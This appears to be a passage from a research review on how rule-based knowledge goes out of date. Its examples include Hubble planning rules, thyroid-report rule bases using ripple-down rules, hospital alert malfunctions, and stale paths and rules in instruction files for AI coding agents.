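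DXLib is the closest of the eight to present-day retrieval. It linked technical documents to a model of the equipment they described, so that engineers could find the relevant passages. It outlasted most of the others, and Nokia still offered the model with the documentation for its equipment. One plausible reason is that customers needed the documentation whether or not anyone used the search program, so Nokia had a motive to keep it correct.

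Nurminen and colleagues conclude that an expert system "very soon becomes obsolete" without proper maintenance and the tools for it. But they reject the view, which they attribute to an earlier study, that successful systems need a stable environment. None of the eight systems they studied had a stable environment. They consider narrow programs the most vulnerable, because a new technology can change the problem so that the program no longer covers it. Their histories are more concrete than Gill's categories, but they chose the most influential and widely used systems, so their sample can't be used to estimate a survival rate.

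### A handover on the Hubble project

Lindenmayer and colleagues describe the move from development to maintenance, one of Gill's four trouble spots. Their program, Transformation, converted astronomers' descriptions of the observations they wanted from the Hubble Space Telescope into the detailed settings the planning software needed. It went into operation in December 1985. Its main designer maintained the rules for the first eight months, then handed them to a member of the software group who had had little contact with the project.

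The new maintainer took over an orderly rule base with seven goals. The rules for each goal or subgoal were in a single file. Anyone who needed a new rule for merging exposures could find several examples to copy in the same file, which was also the place to look if merging went wrong. But it was hard to know what else a new rule might affect.

Two of the program's rules show why. One, filed under merging exposures, cancels certain proposed mergers and relabels the pair of exposures as "unmerged". The other belongs to a different goal, merging alignments, and looks for pairs with that label. A maintainer who edits the first rule and checks only its file will miss the second.

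Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed a program to map these links. They say one rule "feeds" another if the result of one of its actions matches one of the other's conditions. A knowledge base of *n* rules can have at most *n*² links, and the fraction of these that exist measures how entangled the base is. If the fraction is 1, any rule could interfere with any other, and as it falls, the effects of a typical change become more local.

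A maintainer could also use the map to find which rules to reread before adding a new one. These are the rules that use any fact the new rule creates and the other rules that need any fact it deletes. For example, if the new rule deletes a fact that rule 1 creates and rules 2 and 3 need, rules 2 and 3 may fail to fire, while rule 1 works as before. A new rule that modifies a fact does both, so the maintainer has to reread both groups.

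The map includes every rule that a change to another rule might directly affect, given any possible data, even if the two rarely interact in practice. It would not help anyone recognise a stale rule, because a rule about an instrument that no longer exists can still have normal links to other rules. By May 1987 the method had been worked out but not yet programmed, so the paper is good evidence of the problem but weak evidence for the remedy.

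The handover was difficult even though the system had been in operation for less than a year and the telescope was still on the ground, with its launch planned for late 1988. A rule base could be hard to take over simply because only its designer understood its structure. A maintainer who cannot predict the effects of an edit has a reason to put it off.

### What published successes leave out

Other surveys from the period are much more positive than Gill's. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use and described such systems as "indispensable tools for effective management". Nearly all the papers it drew on (97%) had appeared since 1986.

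The 440 systems come from publications, and companies tend to write about a system when it is new and working. They rarely write about failed projects, and few publish a second article when they switch a system off. A count based on articles therefore rises with each new system and never falls. If the 440 systems had been introduced evenly over the seven years to 1993 and gone out of use at the rate implied by Gill's figures, only about 225 would still have been running at the end.

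*The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed UK organisations in general and found that they were making very little use of the technology. It also reports interviews with 12 senior managers about why companies were reluctant to use it. The two surveys are compatible, since 440 systems is a small number compared with all the businesses that could have built one.

Surveys of developers have a related weakness. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* reports what 74 knowledge engineers said mattered for successful implementation, along with examples of systems in use at their organisations. The engineers knew the work well, but a sample of working systems can't show what separates them from abandoned ones. If 90% of surviving systems had a named maintainer, that would suggest maintainers matter only if the share among abandoned systems were much lower.

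Some of the researchers were open about the limits of their data. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, deliberately chose organisations likely to have interesting experience, and reported that growing confidentiality prevented them from giving figures. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from the industry newsletter that Harmon edited, admitted to a "less than scientific methodology", which included asking vendors about their own sales and customers.

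Companies could hide successes as well as failures. *AI memories* describes a 1984 conference at which someone from United Airlines said that a pricing system was earning the company more than $100 million a year. The airline then kept the subject secret for a long time.

Gill's method avoids part of the problem because it counts the failures among the systems in the catalogue. But the catalogue included only systems known in 1987 and missed projects that had already collapsed, so a third is probably too high a survival rate for everything that companies tried. Absorption into ordinary software could instead make the figure too low. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database products, so a company could retire an expert system and keep some of its rules running elsewhere.

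## Medical rule bases that stayed in use

GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, went into routine use in 1984, and its maintainers were still correcting it five years later. Its rules became hard to change, as XCON's did. This experience led to a method called ripple-down rules, which has kept other medical rule bases in use for many years. Hospitals also run large sets of alert rules inside their patient-record systems, and some of those rules stopped working without anyone noticing for years.

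### Thyroid reports in Sydney

GARVAN-ES1 added short comments to laboratory reports of thyroid hormone levels, which family doctors may find hard to interpret. A comment could be, for example, that the results were consistent with an overactive thyroid. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, notes that a 1986 review named it as one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. According to Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. That was a tenth of XCON's size, but its maintainers could add only about two rules a day.

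A rule file from late 1989, *Thyroid Hormone Rules*, helps to explain why. Its attributes and diagnosis numbers match those of GARVAN-ES1, so it is very probably a late version of that program. Rule 21800 in this file concludes that a patient has an overactive thyroid together with some other illness. Reduced to its medical idea, the rule would need only three conditions:

- Thyroid hormone is high, the hormone T3 is normal, and TSH (the hormone that stimulates the thyroid) is low.

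The rule in the file makes 15 separate tests. In plain words, it requires all of the following:

- The patient shows a pattern called "ethy_utsh".
- TSH is low or undetectable.
- Neither measure of free thyroid hormone is borderline, or total thyroid hormone is clearly high.
- The doctor's note contains nothing relevant, or it mentions an illness or an overactive thyroid but no thyroid surgery, tumour, or actual or possible thyroxine treatment.
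- The test is not part of a screening programme.

To understand the first of these conditions, a maintainer has to find rule 12000, which defines "ethy_utsh", and then two more rules that define one of its terms. The name suggests an undetectable TSH, but rule 12000 also accepts patients with no TSH result, which is presumably why rule 21800 tests TSH again. A maintainer who changed rule 12000 to match the name would probably stop rule 21700 from ever firing, because that rule handles the patients with no result.

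The file contains other traces of repair. Five rules carry the remark "possibly wrong see ken". The rule that searches doctors' notes for thyroxine treatment also accepts "throxin" and "thryoxin", which look like additions made after the rule had missed notes with those misspellings. Another rule accepts patients whose free thyroxine result is both missing and normal, which is impossible. Its author must have meant total thyroxine in one of the two places. A neighbouring rule covers the same patients, so the mistake does no harm and nobody using the program would have noticed it.

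Compton and Jansen traced the problems of maintaining GARVAN-ES1 to the way experts explain themselves. In their view, experts justify a decision in a way that depends on the context, and never report how they reached it. A pathologist explaining why a patient does not have a particular disorder might point out that the patient is already ill with something else. That is a good reason for rejecting that disorder in that patient, but it becomes unreliable when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule about ill patients.

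On this account, each "not" in rule 21800 was added after an argument about an earlier case, and much of the rule base's growth came from correcting rules that had been too broad from the start, not rules that had gone stale. A knowledge base can therefore need years of correction even if nothing in its field changes.

### Corrections attached to the rule that erred

DEC responded to a similar problem with a clearer rule language, RIME. Ripple-down rules instead limit where a correction can take effect. The program starts with a default answer, "no thyroid disorder", and works through the rules until no more apply. It returns the answer from the last rule that matched. When that answer is wrong, the maintainer leaves the rule unchanged and attaches an exception, which the program tries only after that rule has matched. The program also stores the case that prompted the exception, called its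 cornerstone case.

Gaines and Compton print three example rules from the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1, each with its case. Each rule's number combines its cornerstone case number with its diagnosis number.

| Rule | When the program tries it | Condition | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.32 | After an earlier rule has failed | T3 and the free thyroxine index are low | 32 |
| 25.11 | After rule 2.32 has matched | TSH is high | 11 |
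| 41.15 | After rule 25.11 has matched | The patient has another illness | 15 |

Diagnosis 32 is the sick euthyroid state, in which another illness lowers the hormone readings of a person with a healthy thyroid. Suppose only the first two rules exist when case 41 arrives. The patient's T3 and free thyroxine index are low and TSH is high, so the program gives diagnosis 11. The expert says the correct diagnosis is 15. The program shows case 41 next to case 25, the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong diagnosis. The two patients differ in several ways, one of which is that only the patient in case 41 has another illness. The expert chooses that difference, and it becomes the condition of rule 41.15.

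Case 25 keeps diagnosis 11 because that patient has no other illness. Case 2 is a better test because that patient has another illness. But the patient's TSH is normal, so rule 25.11 fails, the program never reaches rule 41.15, and the diagnosis is still 32. The expert did not have to think about case 2. If a later patient matches rule 2.32 but not rule 25.11 and gets the wrong diagnosis, the expert adds another exception to rule 2.32, and the program tries that exception only when rule 25.11 has failed.

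The rebuilt program had about 550 rules, which were simpler than the old ones. Gaines and Compton report that maintainers could add ten rules an hour, which over an eight-hour day is 40 times the old rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because rebuilding a program from stored cases with known answers is easier than extending one that doctors are using.

The method also produces a longer rule base than necessary. A learning program that analysed the same 9,514 cases all at once covered them with 174 rules containing 478 conditions, while the hand-built version had 550 rules and 731 conditions. An expert writes each exception in response to a single mistake and cannot see which broader rule would have covered several mistakes. The extra length matters less than it did for R1, because people can change part of the rule base without reading all of it.

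A more serious limit is that the method protects only stored cases. The laboratory may already have reported on other ill patients with high TSH, for whom the expert accepted diagnosis 11. Because the expert changed no rule for these patients, the program did not store their cases. Rule 41.15 would now give such patients a different diagnosis, and no check would reveal it.

Stored cases can also go stale. If the correct diagnosis for case 25 changes, the program will still treat the old answer as one to preserve. Richards explains that in the purest form of the method, maintainers never delete or alter a rule, so an outdated rule remains underneath its exceptions. Richards also describes a 2005 study by Yoshida and Motoda, which found that deleting and pruning rules in a related method was very effective when conditions changed over time. Ripple-down rules are therefore good at preventing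 edits from breaking other rules, but less good at dealing with staleness.

### How quickly thyroid rules lost accuracy

Gaines and Compton also measured staleness directly, which few studies of expert systems did. They divided 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990 into eight successive sets of 5,434. They used a program to learn a rule base from each set, then tested each rule base on the other seven sets.

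Rules learned from the first set were wrong on 4.3% of cases in the second set and 12.3% in the last. Rules from the fifth set were wrong on 3.9% of cases in both the sixth and eighth sets. Even when the error rate was steady, the rules were wrong on about 4% of new cases, probably because the earlier cases had not covered every situation. Only the increase above this level suggests that the rules had gone out of date.

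The increase was very uneven. In a finer analysis, Gaines and Compton found the largest disruption in 1984, which they connect with changes the hospital made to its procedures when work on the expert system began. Prediction improved steadily from 1985 to 1990. DEC's rules went out of date because the company kept releasing new products. In the thyroid case, the disease stayed much the same, but the hospital changed how it handled the tests. A fixed annual rate of decay, such as one might calculate for XCON, would have been misleading here. An annual review would have been more than the rules needed in most years and too little in 1984.

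### Pathologists as maintainers

PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, was the first program built on ripple-down rules to enter routine use, around 1990. It commented on thyroid tests, blood gases and several other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of the job, without programming skills or help from a knowledge engineer. The rule base passed 950 rules in nine months, or about five rules per working day. *Ripple down rules* (Compton, Edwards and colleagues, 1992) describes building the rules as a minor daily task for the expert.

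PEIRS could reach only one conclusion per case, so when a report needed several comments, the pathologist had to write rules for combinations of them. If a report might need any of ten comments on one matter and any of ten on another, the pathologist could end up writing rules for 100 combinations instead of 20 separate comments. A later version of the method allowed several conclusions at once, but two rules could then produce the same wrong comment, and the expert had to attach the same exception to both. Commercial versions make the second correction automatically.

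Laboratories kept using the method, and by 2009, according to Richards, 14 of them had built about 100 knowledge bases with commercial software from Pacific Knowledge Systems. Experts took about a minute on average to add a rule, even in knowledge bases with thousands of rules. Compton, in *Ripple Down Rules*, mentions a laboratory with more than 16,000 rules, over twice as many as XCON had in 1987. At a minute each, adding those rules would take about 270 hours, or less than two months for one person. This suggests that a growing rule base need not become harder to change if its structure keeps the rules from interfering with each other. However, choosing a comment is simpler than configuring a computer, so DEC may not have been able to maintain XCON with so little work.

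*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) drew on the company's logs of user activity and found that experts continued to add knowledge over years. The knowledge bases survived because each correction took little effort and the person who noticed a mistake could correct it immediately.

Most of these figures come from people who developed or sold the method. Laboratories also suit it unusually well, because test results arrive in a fixed format and a pathologist already has reason to look at them. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017) explains that the software holds the first report of each kind until an expert approves it. The expert can then choose to release identical reports automatically.

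According to Beamtree (2023), which sells the software, 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories handled 7.5 million reports over six months of 2011, and the software released 85.4% of them without a check by a pathologist. The remaining 1.1 million came to about 500 a day for each laboratory, so experts still had many to review. But those were reports with unfamiliar patterns, or with patterns that an expert had marked for checking. A report with a familiar, unmarked pattern would have gone out unchecked even if its comment had become outdated. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* tested a similar safeguard, a warning whenever a case differs from those the program has seen before. Such a warning reveals missing knowledge, but it can miss an outdated rule that still matches ordinary-looking cases.

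### An alert that faded out over three years

Most computerized rules in hospitals now belong to clinical decision support, software in the patient record that shows doctors reminders and warnings. Wright, Hickman and colleagues, a different group from the one that built PROSE, investigated four failures of this software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). They had access to the source code, the records of when each alert fired, and the people who had built the system.

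One rule concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often disturbs the thyroid. The system suggested a TSH test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009, the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

The change of code had no visible effect at first. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them. New patients had the new code, which the alert did not recognize, but it would not have fired in their first year on the drug anyway. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started.

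In February 2013, Adam Wright chose this alert as an example while demonstrating the system for a comparison of vendors' software. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital's staff found the cause and corrected the rule the next day, 39 months after the code had changed.

Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a line to the daily counts from normal days, allowing for weekends and gradual growth. The alert should have fired about 33,293 times during the malfunction. It fired 23,519 times, so about 9,774 alerts, or 29%, were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller than this, because one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly. The researchers did not estimate how many patients missed a test or came to harm.

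The medical advice in the rule was correct throughout, but the number that linked it to the drug had become outdated. A doctor reviewing the rule's medical content would therefore have found nothing to change.

After this discovery, the team graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired and looked for odd patterns. They also investigated two surges in alerts.

| Alert | Cause of the failure | Estimated effect | Duration |
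|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | 39 months |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A separate drug-classification service failed | 69,592 alerts too many | 19 days |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade introduced a fault | 859,182 alerts too many | A few days |

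Both failures that suppressed alerts lasted for more than two years, while both that produced too many ended within weeks. Four cases are few, but there is reason to expect the same difference elsewhere, because a doctor who sees no reminder usually has no way of knowing that there should have been one. Unnecessary reminders are easier to notice. During the upgrade fault, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed suggestions for a mammogram and a Pap smear, and users reported the problem immediately.

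A rule's history can also be hard to reconstruct, as it was for the lead alert. Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking without specifying which values should match. The system treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Knowledge engineers had to record every edit by hand in a separate database, but it had no entry for this rule after 2006. A fault in the automatic log had scrambled the history. The team finally found the added conditions by restoring old backup tapes. Someone had later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

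In two of the four cases, the problem began with an attempt to make the system easier to maintain. One was the upgrade, in which programmers had also tidied the code that handled reminders. In the other, the rule for heart patients referred to classes of drugs instead of listing each drug, so that nobody would have to edit it whenever a new drug appeared. This made the rule depend on the classification service. When that service wrongly reported that the classes were empty, the rule recommended antiplatelet drugs for patients who were already taking them.

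### How common such failures are

Wright and colleagues then sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed software upgrades, 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields, and 12 blamed someone switching a rule on or off by mistake. Twenty-four said they had found malfunctions through reports from users, but only nine through ongoing testing.

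The sample is small, and people who had trouble were probably more likely to reply, so the 93% figure does not apply to hospitals in general. There is also a bias in the other direction, because officers could report only the failures they knew about, and those who depend on user complaints will rarely hear about an alert that has stopped. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

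Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns in several organisations that used different record systems. Rules malfunctioned after updates to codes, after upgrades and after moves between computing environments. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine more cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or through the skin. These included both false alerts and missing ones. The Boston hospital's homemade software was therefore not the main explanation. None of these studies gives the share of all rules that fail in a year.

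### Which checks would have worked

When the lead rule broke, the hospital tested only the rule that a knowledge engineer had meant to change. Ripple-down software reruns its rules on stored "cornerstone cases" after each edit. If the hospital's staff had done the same with stored patient records, the record of a two-year-old without a lead test would have revealed the mistake the same day.

The same check would have missed the amiodarone failure. Nobody had edited the rule, so nothing would have prompted a test. Even if staff had run one, a patient record stored before November 2009 would still have had code 40, and the alert would have fired correctly. To find the fault, they would have needed a new patient record with the current code. Somebody therefore has to keep the test cases up to date as well as the rules.

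The amiodarone rule had maintainers, but they did not know about a change that mattered to it, so better ownership would not have been enough either. Brigham and Women's had a knowledge-management team and, in Wright and colleagues' judgement, advanced tools for the work. In the failures that Gill described, by contrast, the people who understood a system had left. Wright and colleagues recommend that hospitals reliably tell rule maintainers about changes to codes, that the software for managing codes show which rules a change will affect, and that hospitals monitor alerts continuously. Monitoring would easily have caught the failure of the lead alert, which stopped altogether, but a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert is harder to tell from an ordinary change in prescribing.

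More recent work has concentrated on alerts that fire too often. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch et al., 2025), a study mostly by Mayo Clinic staff, presents a method for finding and correcting faulty alerts that interrupt doctors. It starts from the observation that doctors override many of these alerts and grow tired of them. This is a real problem, and records of overridden alerts are easy to collect. But doctors can override only alerts that appear, so searching those records would not have led anyone to the amiodarone rule.

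## Records of change in the files written for coding agents

Developers usually keep instruction files in the same repository as the code they describe, and the repository stores every past version of both. Researchers can therefore measure how often a statement goes out of date and how soon developers correct it, which the hospital studies could not do. The largest such study estimates that about 2% of the file paths in instruction files were wrong. About 1% of correct paths went out of date each month, and developers fixed most of these. Rules about how the code should be organised were wrong far more often, but most of the wrong ones had been wrong since they were written.

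### Checking 41,090 paths

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. They concentrated on paths because a program can easily check whether a folder listed in an instruction file, such as `src/server/db/` for the database code, exists. It is harder for a program to check whether a team still prefers short functions.

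Their program collected all 41,090 paths that were formatted as code or drawn in a folder diagram, and looked for each among the project's current files. It accepted a path that matched the end of a longer one, because some instruction files describe a single package inside a large repository. It could not find 2,182 of the paths, or 5.3%.

Most of these were false alarms. A language model proposed a label for each of 180 missing paths, and the first author checked the evidence and chose the final label. Only 42% were real errors. The rest included placeholders, folders that the software creates when it runs, and text that the program had misread. Multiplying 5.3% by 0.42 gives the estimate of 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 2.6%. The program rarely made the opposite mistake. Of 100 paths it did find, 99 were correct.

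The same method gave 3.5% for README files, which developers write for people. The interval is wide (2.7 to 4.6%) because READMEs name few paths. The two kinds of document are therefore probably about equally accurate, and developers do not seem to be more careless when they write for agents.

### Stale or wrong from the start

Ghimire and Damian then replayed each file's history one commit (a saved set of changes) at a time. Of the 2,182 missing paths, 445 had existed when somebody wrote them down and 1,737 had not. On these raw counts, staleness would account for only about a fifth of the missing paths.

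But most of the false alarms were among the paths that had never existed. In the hand-checked sample, 30 of the 32 stale paths (94%) were real errors, compared with 31% of the paths that had never existed. Applying these rates to the raw counts leaves about 417 stale paths (44%) and 538 that were wrong from the start (56%).

The second group included files that developers had renamed before anyone wrote the instruction, folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and a few files that seem to have been invented. A program that checked each path as soon as someone wrote it would catch all of these but miss the other 44%, which were correct when written.

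### One reference in a hundred, one repository in four

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) found stale references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. They used DOCER, an existing checker for READMEs and wikis, which extracts the names of functions, libraries, scripts and files. It searches for each name in the code as it stood when developers first committed the instruction file, and again in the current code. A name that appears only in the older code counts as stale. In one project, CLAUDE.md still named a function, `runDAGs`, that developers had apparently renamed while rewriting the user interface.

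The 23.0% is a share of repositories, whereas the 2.2% is a share of paths. DOCER confirmed 18,048 references in the original code, about 51 per repository, and 230 of them (1.27%) later went stale. One stale reference is enough to put a repository among the 23.0%, and the median affected repository had exactly one. If every repository had 51 references and stale ones fell at random, the share of repositories with at least one would be even higher:

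1 − (1 − 0.0127)^51 ≈ 48%

The real share is about half of that, partly because stale references cluster in some repositories. Ghimire and Damian's data show the same effect. Their program did not find 5.3% of paths, but 28% of projects had at least one missing path.

The two studies find similar rates when both count only stale references. Treude and Baltes inspected 50 of the references that DOCER had flagged and judged 32 (64%) to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and six to be ambiguous. This lowers their rate from 1.27% to about 0.8% of references. In Ghimire and Damian's study, 44% of the 2.2% were stale, which is about 1% of paths.

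Both rates have other sources of error. Only one person inspected the 50 references, and DOCER cannot detect a stale name that developers added in a later edit, because it starts from the file's first version.

The two samples also come from the same source, which Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*. The researchers selected repositories with at least two contributors, at least 352 commits and a commit in the previous six months. These criteria exclude toy projects, but also abandoned projects. If upkeep lapses when maintainers leave, as it did with many of Gill's expert systems, both studies omit the worst cases.

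Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, found much higher shares in 452 of the most popular repositories on GitHub. In the median file that named any paths, the study counted 22% of them as missing. Much of the difference comes from the method. Gholinejad's program looked for a bare file name, such as `config.ts`, only in the top folder and next to the instruction file, so it counted a file deeper in the repository as missing. Leaving out bare names and common build folders lowers the median to 9.5%. Even this figure probably overstates the share of wrong instructions, because nobody checked by hand how many of the remaining paths were real errors.

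### Fixed at once or left alone

Ghimire and Damian measured how quickly paths go stale by following 44,732 that were correct when written. They could follow some paths for longer than others, so they counted in claim-months, each equal to one path followed for one month. Code changes made 1,151 paths stale, a rate of 0.99 per 100 claim-months.

Developers had corrected or removed 706 of these stale paths (61%) by the end of the study. In 61% of the fixes, they changed the instruction at the same time as the code, usually in the same commit. They made 75% of the fixes on the same day, and only 8% took more than a month. Most of the paths they didn't fix that day were still there when the study ended. These 445 paths had been stale for a median of 59 days.

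About 430 of the 1,151 paths were fixed in the same commit that made them stale, so no saved version contained the mismatch, and an agent that loaded a saved version could not have been misled by them. The remaining 720 or so give a rate of about 0.6 per 100 claim-months, which better measures how often agents are exposed to newly stale paths.

These files are easier to repair quickly than the hospital's amiodarone alert, whose maintainers did not know about the change that broke it. A programmer who moves a folder can search the repository for its old name and find the instruction that uses it, along with the code. Coding agents can do the same, and may have made some of the same-day fixes.

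The repair rate also varied by file type. Developers fixed 73% of stale paths in AGENTS.md, 59% in CLAUDE.md and 43% in the instruction files for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant.

### From a monthly rate to a forecast

The median project in the study named nine paths. At a rate of 0.99 per 100 claim-months, 9 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.089 paths would go stale each month, or about one every eleven months. If developers fix 61% of stale paths, one that stays wrong would appear about every 29 months. At these rates, a typical project could keep its paths correct with very little work.

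The eleven-month forecast is uncertain because Ghimire and Damian followed paths for a median of only 1.7 months. It also assumes a constant rate, which the data do not support. Among the stale paths with a known removal date, half had lasted 20 days or less, and only 16% had lasted more than three months.

Part of this early peak comes from the short follow-up, since researchers who watch a path for six weeks cannot see it go stale in its tenth month. But that doesn't seem to explain all of it. By a rough calculation, if the removal rate were constant and follow-up times were similar, half of the removals would have come within about 55 days, not 20. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers may still be reorganising the code when they write the file. If so, the rate should fall as a project settles, and nine paths would last longer than the forecast implies.

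The rate could also jump later if developers reorganise the code, as it did for the Sydney thyroid rules in 1984. A study with the typical two-month window would miss most such events.

These figures are not directly comparable with XCON's, where half of the rules changed every year, because the XCON figure counts rules that people edited for any reason. At 0.99 per 100 claim-months, about 11% of paths would go stale in a year, but this rate counts only paths whose file or folder disappeared, whether or not anybody edited the instruction.

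Counting edits gives a very different result. Besides correcting or removing 706 stale paths, developers deleted 4,776 paths that were still valid. The total is 5,482 changes over roughly 116,000 claim-months, or 4.7 per 100 claim-months. At that rate, developers would change or delete about 43% of the paths in a year. This is close to XCON's figure, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because deleting a line of text is much less work than revising a rule that interacts with others. The choice of what to count can still change the apparent rate about fourfold.

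Developers' reasons for editing also make edits a poor measure of staleness. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, analysed 1,540 changes to agents' rules in 83 projects. More than half of the changes added context or enriched what was there. In a survey of 99 practitioners, 78% reported changing rules mainly to correct an AI's mistakes. A developer may add context or try to correct an AI's mistakes while every existing instruction is still correct.

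### Rules that the code already broke

Some instruction files also contain dependency rules, which limit which parts of a program may use other parts or an outside library. For example, a rule might forbid the user interface from using the database code directly. Ghimire and Damian searched for such rules and had a language model translate each one into a form a program could test. The first author reviewed every translation, which left 184 testable rules from 115 projects.

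The program tested each rule against the code's import statements, the lines with which one file brings in code from elsewhere. It flagged 51 rules as broken from the time they were written, and human review confirmed 33, or 18% of all the rules tested. Most of the false alarms came from translations that had missed the rule's meaning or an exception to it. The program also missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 that had seemed intact. If the same share applies to all 129 such rules, another 16 were broken at some point, and the total rises to about 27%.

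Very little of this was decay. Even before human review, only four of the 184 rules appeared to hold at first and break later. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Later violations were rare, with 14 confirmed among 7,480 commits that changed code covered by a rule. Commits with traces of a coding agent broke rules somewhat more often than others, but 14 cases are too few to establish a difference.

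Many of these rules seem to describe the code a team wants rather than the code it has. One project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, and explained that the team was removing it. The number of forbidden imports fell from 132 when the rule was written to 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned a standard data-handling library from its business code, which used the library in 107 places at both dates.

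Such a rule may still be good advice for new code, but it misleads when it does not mention the exceptions. A new employee who noticed 107 of them could ask a colleague whether the rule still applied, but an agent has only the rule and the code. Experiments are needed to find out how it resolves the conflict.

Cai and colleagues also found that projects often fail to follow their own rules. For 160 rule changes, they compared the relevant project files with the rule before and after the change. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Developers may have improved the code and the rule together, so the increase doesn't show that editing a rule makes a project follow it. Still, the results show that a rule and the code can disagree for reasons other than age.

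### Files that nobody has edited

Several researchers have used a simpler sign of neglect, the share of instruction files that have not changed since they were created. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) treats any file with only one commit as faulty. *Agent READMEs* (2025), by contrast, concludes from commit histories that developers treat these files as evolving configuration.

The counts vary widely with the sample. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, reports the highest count, which includes everything in Claude's configuration folder, not just instruction files. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined AGENTS.md files when the format was newer. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, used a database of pull requests (proposed changes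 for a project to review) submitted by coding agents, so their study missed edits that people made in other ways. Zarzycki (2026) reports the lowest counts in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of active repositories that at least 1,000 users had starred.

| Source | Files | Only one recorded change, including creation |
|---|---|---|
| Madatha | 6,145 configuration files for Claude, Cursor and Copilot | 58% |
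| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | 155 AGENTS.md files | 50% |
| Shanto and colleagues | 448 instruction files | 40% |
| Ghimire and Damian | 3,602 instruction files | 38% |
| Zarzycki | CLAUDE.md files in popular repositories | 32% |
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md files in popular repositories | 20% |

Many of the unedited files were still new. The median file in Madatha's sample was four months old. Madatha adjusted for this by dividing each file's number of commits by its age, and found 0.4 commits a month, compared with 0.6 for files that automate testing and release. On that measure, developers neglected agents' files somewhat, but much less than the 58% suggests.

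An unedited file may also have nothing wrong with it. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 38% of files had never been edited, but only 6.8% of projects had an unfixed stale path. Even if all of those paths were in unedited files, about four-fifths of the unedited files would have had none. Having only one commit is therefore weak evidence that a file is stale, at least for paths.

Gholinejad tested the link between neglect and error more directly. The median file had gone 48 days without an update, during which its repository had received 229 commits. If errors simply accumulated, files that had gone unchanged through more commits should have had more broken paths. They had slightly fewer, with a correlation of −0.15, and the correlation was close to zero (0.03) when Gholinejad compared repositories instead of files. A positive result would have strengthened the case for the paper's proposed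 system for detecting outdated knowledge, so there is little reason to suspect bias here.

The result fits the finding that many wrong paths are wrong from the start and that others go stale early. But it comes from a single date, and the files differ in ways that could hide a real effect. A file that names only a few permanent folders needs few updates and will have few broken paths, while one that describes the code in detail may have more of both.

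### One main editor, often unnamed

Shanto and colleagues studied who edits instruction files, using 943 pull requests that affected 448 files in 283 repositories. The median file had one author. The most active author's average share of the edits ranged from 88% for Copilot instructions to 96% for AGENTS.md.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear that upkeep rests on one person, because the median file had only two recorded edits. With one edit, the top author's share is 100% by definition, and with two it can only be 50% or 100%. Among Copilot files, 48% had a single edit. Excluding those files lowers the top author's average share from 88% to about 78%, and excluding single-edit CLAUDE.md files lowers it from 91% to about 86%. One person still does most of the recorded work, but often that is a single change. DEC's group of maintainers would be a poor comparison, because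 most of these files have never needed a group.

Few files name anyone to ask. Shanto and colleagues found a section on ownership or contacts in 18.8% of instruction files. That figure averages the rates for four formats, so 65 Cursor files count as much as 1,677 AGENTS.md files. Counted by file, the share is about 21%. Some of these sections may name the people responsible for the code rather than the instructions. If a file has no such section, the repository still records who made each edit, though that person may have left the project.

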